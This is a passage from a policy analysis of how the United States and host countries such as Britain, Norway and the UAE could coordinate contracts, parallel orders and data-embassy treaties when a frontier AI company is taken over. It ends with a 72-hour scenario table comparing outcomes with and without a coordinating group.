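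Contract conditions are the quickest to arrange. Northmoor could require its UAE landlord to limit outgoing data, shut down servers that lose their keys, and admit inspectors. But if the landlord refused in a crisis, the US government could only claim damages. Conditions in an American chip license are stronger because breaking them could mean losing future chips.

Parallel orders are supportive measures that each host drafts in advance and holds until needed. Governments can act quickly this way, as Britain did with Landsbanki. But the orders might conflict. If Norway told its operator to delete the weights and Britain told Northmoor to preserve all evidence, the company could not obey both.

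Authorities would probably rely mainly on parallel orders and contract conditions in the first few days. Statutes and treaties are better suited to later questions, such as who owns the English subsidiary's research and who pays the landlord.

### Data embassies

Estonia keeps government data on servers in Luxembourg under the *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017). This treaty is the closest existing example of governments agreeing in advance on terms for a computing site abroad. Luxembourg's police and courts may not search or seize the premises, and its officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, except in an emergency such as a fire. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process. Three arbitrators settle any dispute that the two governments cannot resolve, and either government can end the agreement with 24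 months' notice.

Luxembourg's government told its parliament that this so-called data embassy is not legally an embassy. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply, so the two states had to write each protection into the treaty. They signed it only seven months after a first memorandum, but they were friendly EU members dealing with one set of servers.

Northmoor could not copy these terms unchanged. They protect equipment that belongs to the Estonian state, while the UAE site would still belong to Northmoor's landlord after a takeover. The treaty also gives no immunity to people, so a host country could still question or detain the engineers.

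Under one clause, if the treaty ends and Luxembourg cannot tell who Estonia's authorized representative is, it must keep the data safe and hand it over only to a legal representative. A similar rule for Northmoor's weights would be very useful in a disputed takeover, because a host would know what to do if two rival boards both demanded the weights.

Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to companies. Its draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 describes three kinds of site, which Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) compares:

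- A private hub is for a foreign government's own use, and that country's law applies under an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub belongs to an operator that serves itself or its customers. It also needs an agreement between the two states, and the foreign country's law governs the operator's services.
- A virtual hub belongs to a Saudi provider. The law of an approved foreign state governs customers' content, and no agreement between states is necessarily required.

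If Northmoor ran an extended hub under American law, an American takeover statute might apply inside a building in Riyadh. That would be a remarkable concession by Saudi Arabia, which might not honor it in a crisis. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* (2025) points to wording in the draft law that protects the kingdom's "safety, national security, and sovereignty". Depending on the type of hub, the privileges would last for an agreed period or up to 120 days, presumably counted from the end of the arrangement. That is enough time to move files but too short to replace a large data center. Saudi Arabia had not enacted the draft by May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

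### Takeovers for abusive ends

The more easily a takeover takes effect abroad, the more a government gains by misusing it. A president might seize Northmoor to spy on opponents or to deny its tools to a rival party, and a statute with automatic recognition would require British and Norwegian officials to help. This is a present concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, writes that the Trump administration is already regularly blocking the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria" (ARI (2026)).

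ARI's proposal would let the US government act against developers in an emergency, subject to prompt review by a judge. Hosts could make that review a condition of their help. They could also limit recognition to measures that stop people from copying or running a model, excluding those that let the home state use it. Recognition could lapse after 14 days unless the host renewed it, and the statute could let a host refuse recognition if the takeover served a political or discriminatory purpose.

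None of this would fully prevent abuse. Judges in the home state may be timid or partisan, and even a prompt review takes days. A host may also be unable to tell a real emergency from an invented one if the evidence is secret. Most importantly, a host's refusal protects only assets outside the home state. The US government would still have the weights in Texas, and under the reasoning in the Koza case it could probably still vote the parent's shares in England. Parallel orders carry less risk of abuse than automatic recognition because each host has to decide to help.

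### The first 72 hours

Suppose the US government considers Northmoor's newest model dangerous and takes over the company, under an act of Congress, at 6 p.m. on a Friday in winter. It is 11 p.m. in London, midnight in Oslo and 3 a.m. on Saturday in Abu Dhabi. An American cloud company runs the Norwegian site. The weights are a one-terabyte file.

| Time | Without a group | With a group |
|---|---|---|
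| Two hours before | No host knows | The American duty officer calls Britain, Norway and the UAE |
| Hour 0 | The government takes the shares, appoints a new board and withholds the keys | The same |
| Hours 0–2 | The UAE operator receives orders from people it has never heard of, and leaves the servers on while it tries to reach a minister | The UAE issues its prepared order, and the operator shuts down the servers while an American engineer watches |
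| Hours 2–12 | An engineer in the UAE copies the weights to another site; the cloud company stops the Norwegian servers | Members check server logs against their list of copies; Norway confirms that its servers are off |
| Hours 12–24 | British ministers learn the details from the news and bar the English subsidiary from sending research abroad | Britain freezes transfers of the research but lets staff work on older models |
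| Hours 24–48 | A customer persuades a Norwegian court to order Northmoor to preserve its files; Washington threatens to stop chip deliveries to the UAE | The United States shows its evidence to the hosts; the UAE asks for more computing time |
| Hour 72 | The UAE has a working model and the United States has a dispute with three governments | The known copies are off, and members are arguing about money and how long the orders should last |

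The most useful steps in the right-hand column depend on work done before Friday. Calling the UAE two hours early could give an engineer there time to send the whole file abroad. If Northmoor's contract already capped outgoing data at 10 megabits a second, less than 1 percent of the file could leave in that time. The cap would not stop someone from copying the weights onto local disks and carrying them out.

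The United States could avoid that risk by calling Britain and Norway early and the UAE only at hour 0. The UAE would eventually find out that the others had been called first, and it would have less reason to trust the next call. If an agreement promised every host notice no later than the change of keys, the United States could give the UAE the shorter warning without breaking a promise.

The UAE could also take part in every exercise and then refuse to issue its order. The United States would then have only the keys, the chip licenses and whatever the contracts allow, much as it would without a group. But it would learn of the refusal within two hours instead of discovering on Monday that a copy was running, and it could ask Britain and Norway to help press the UAE while there were still few copies to find.
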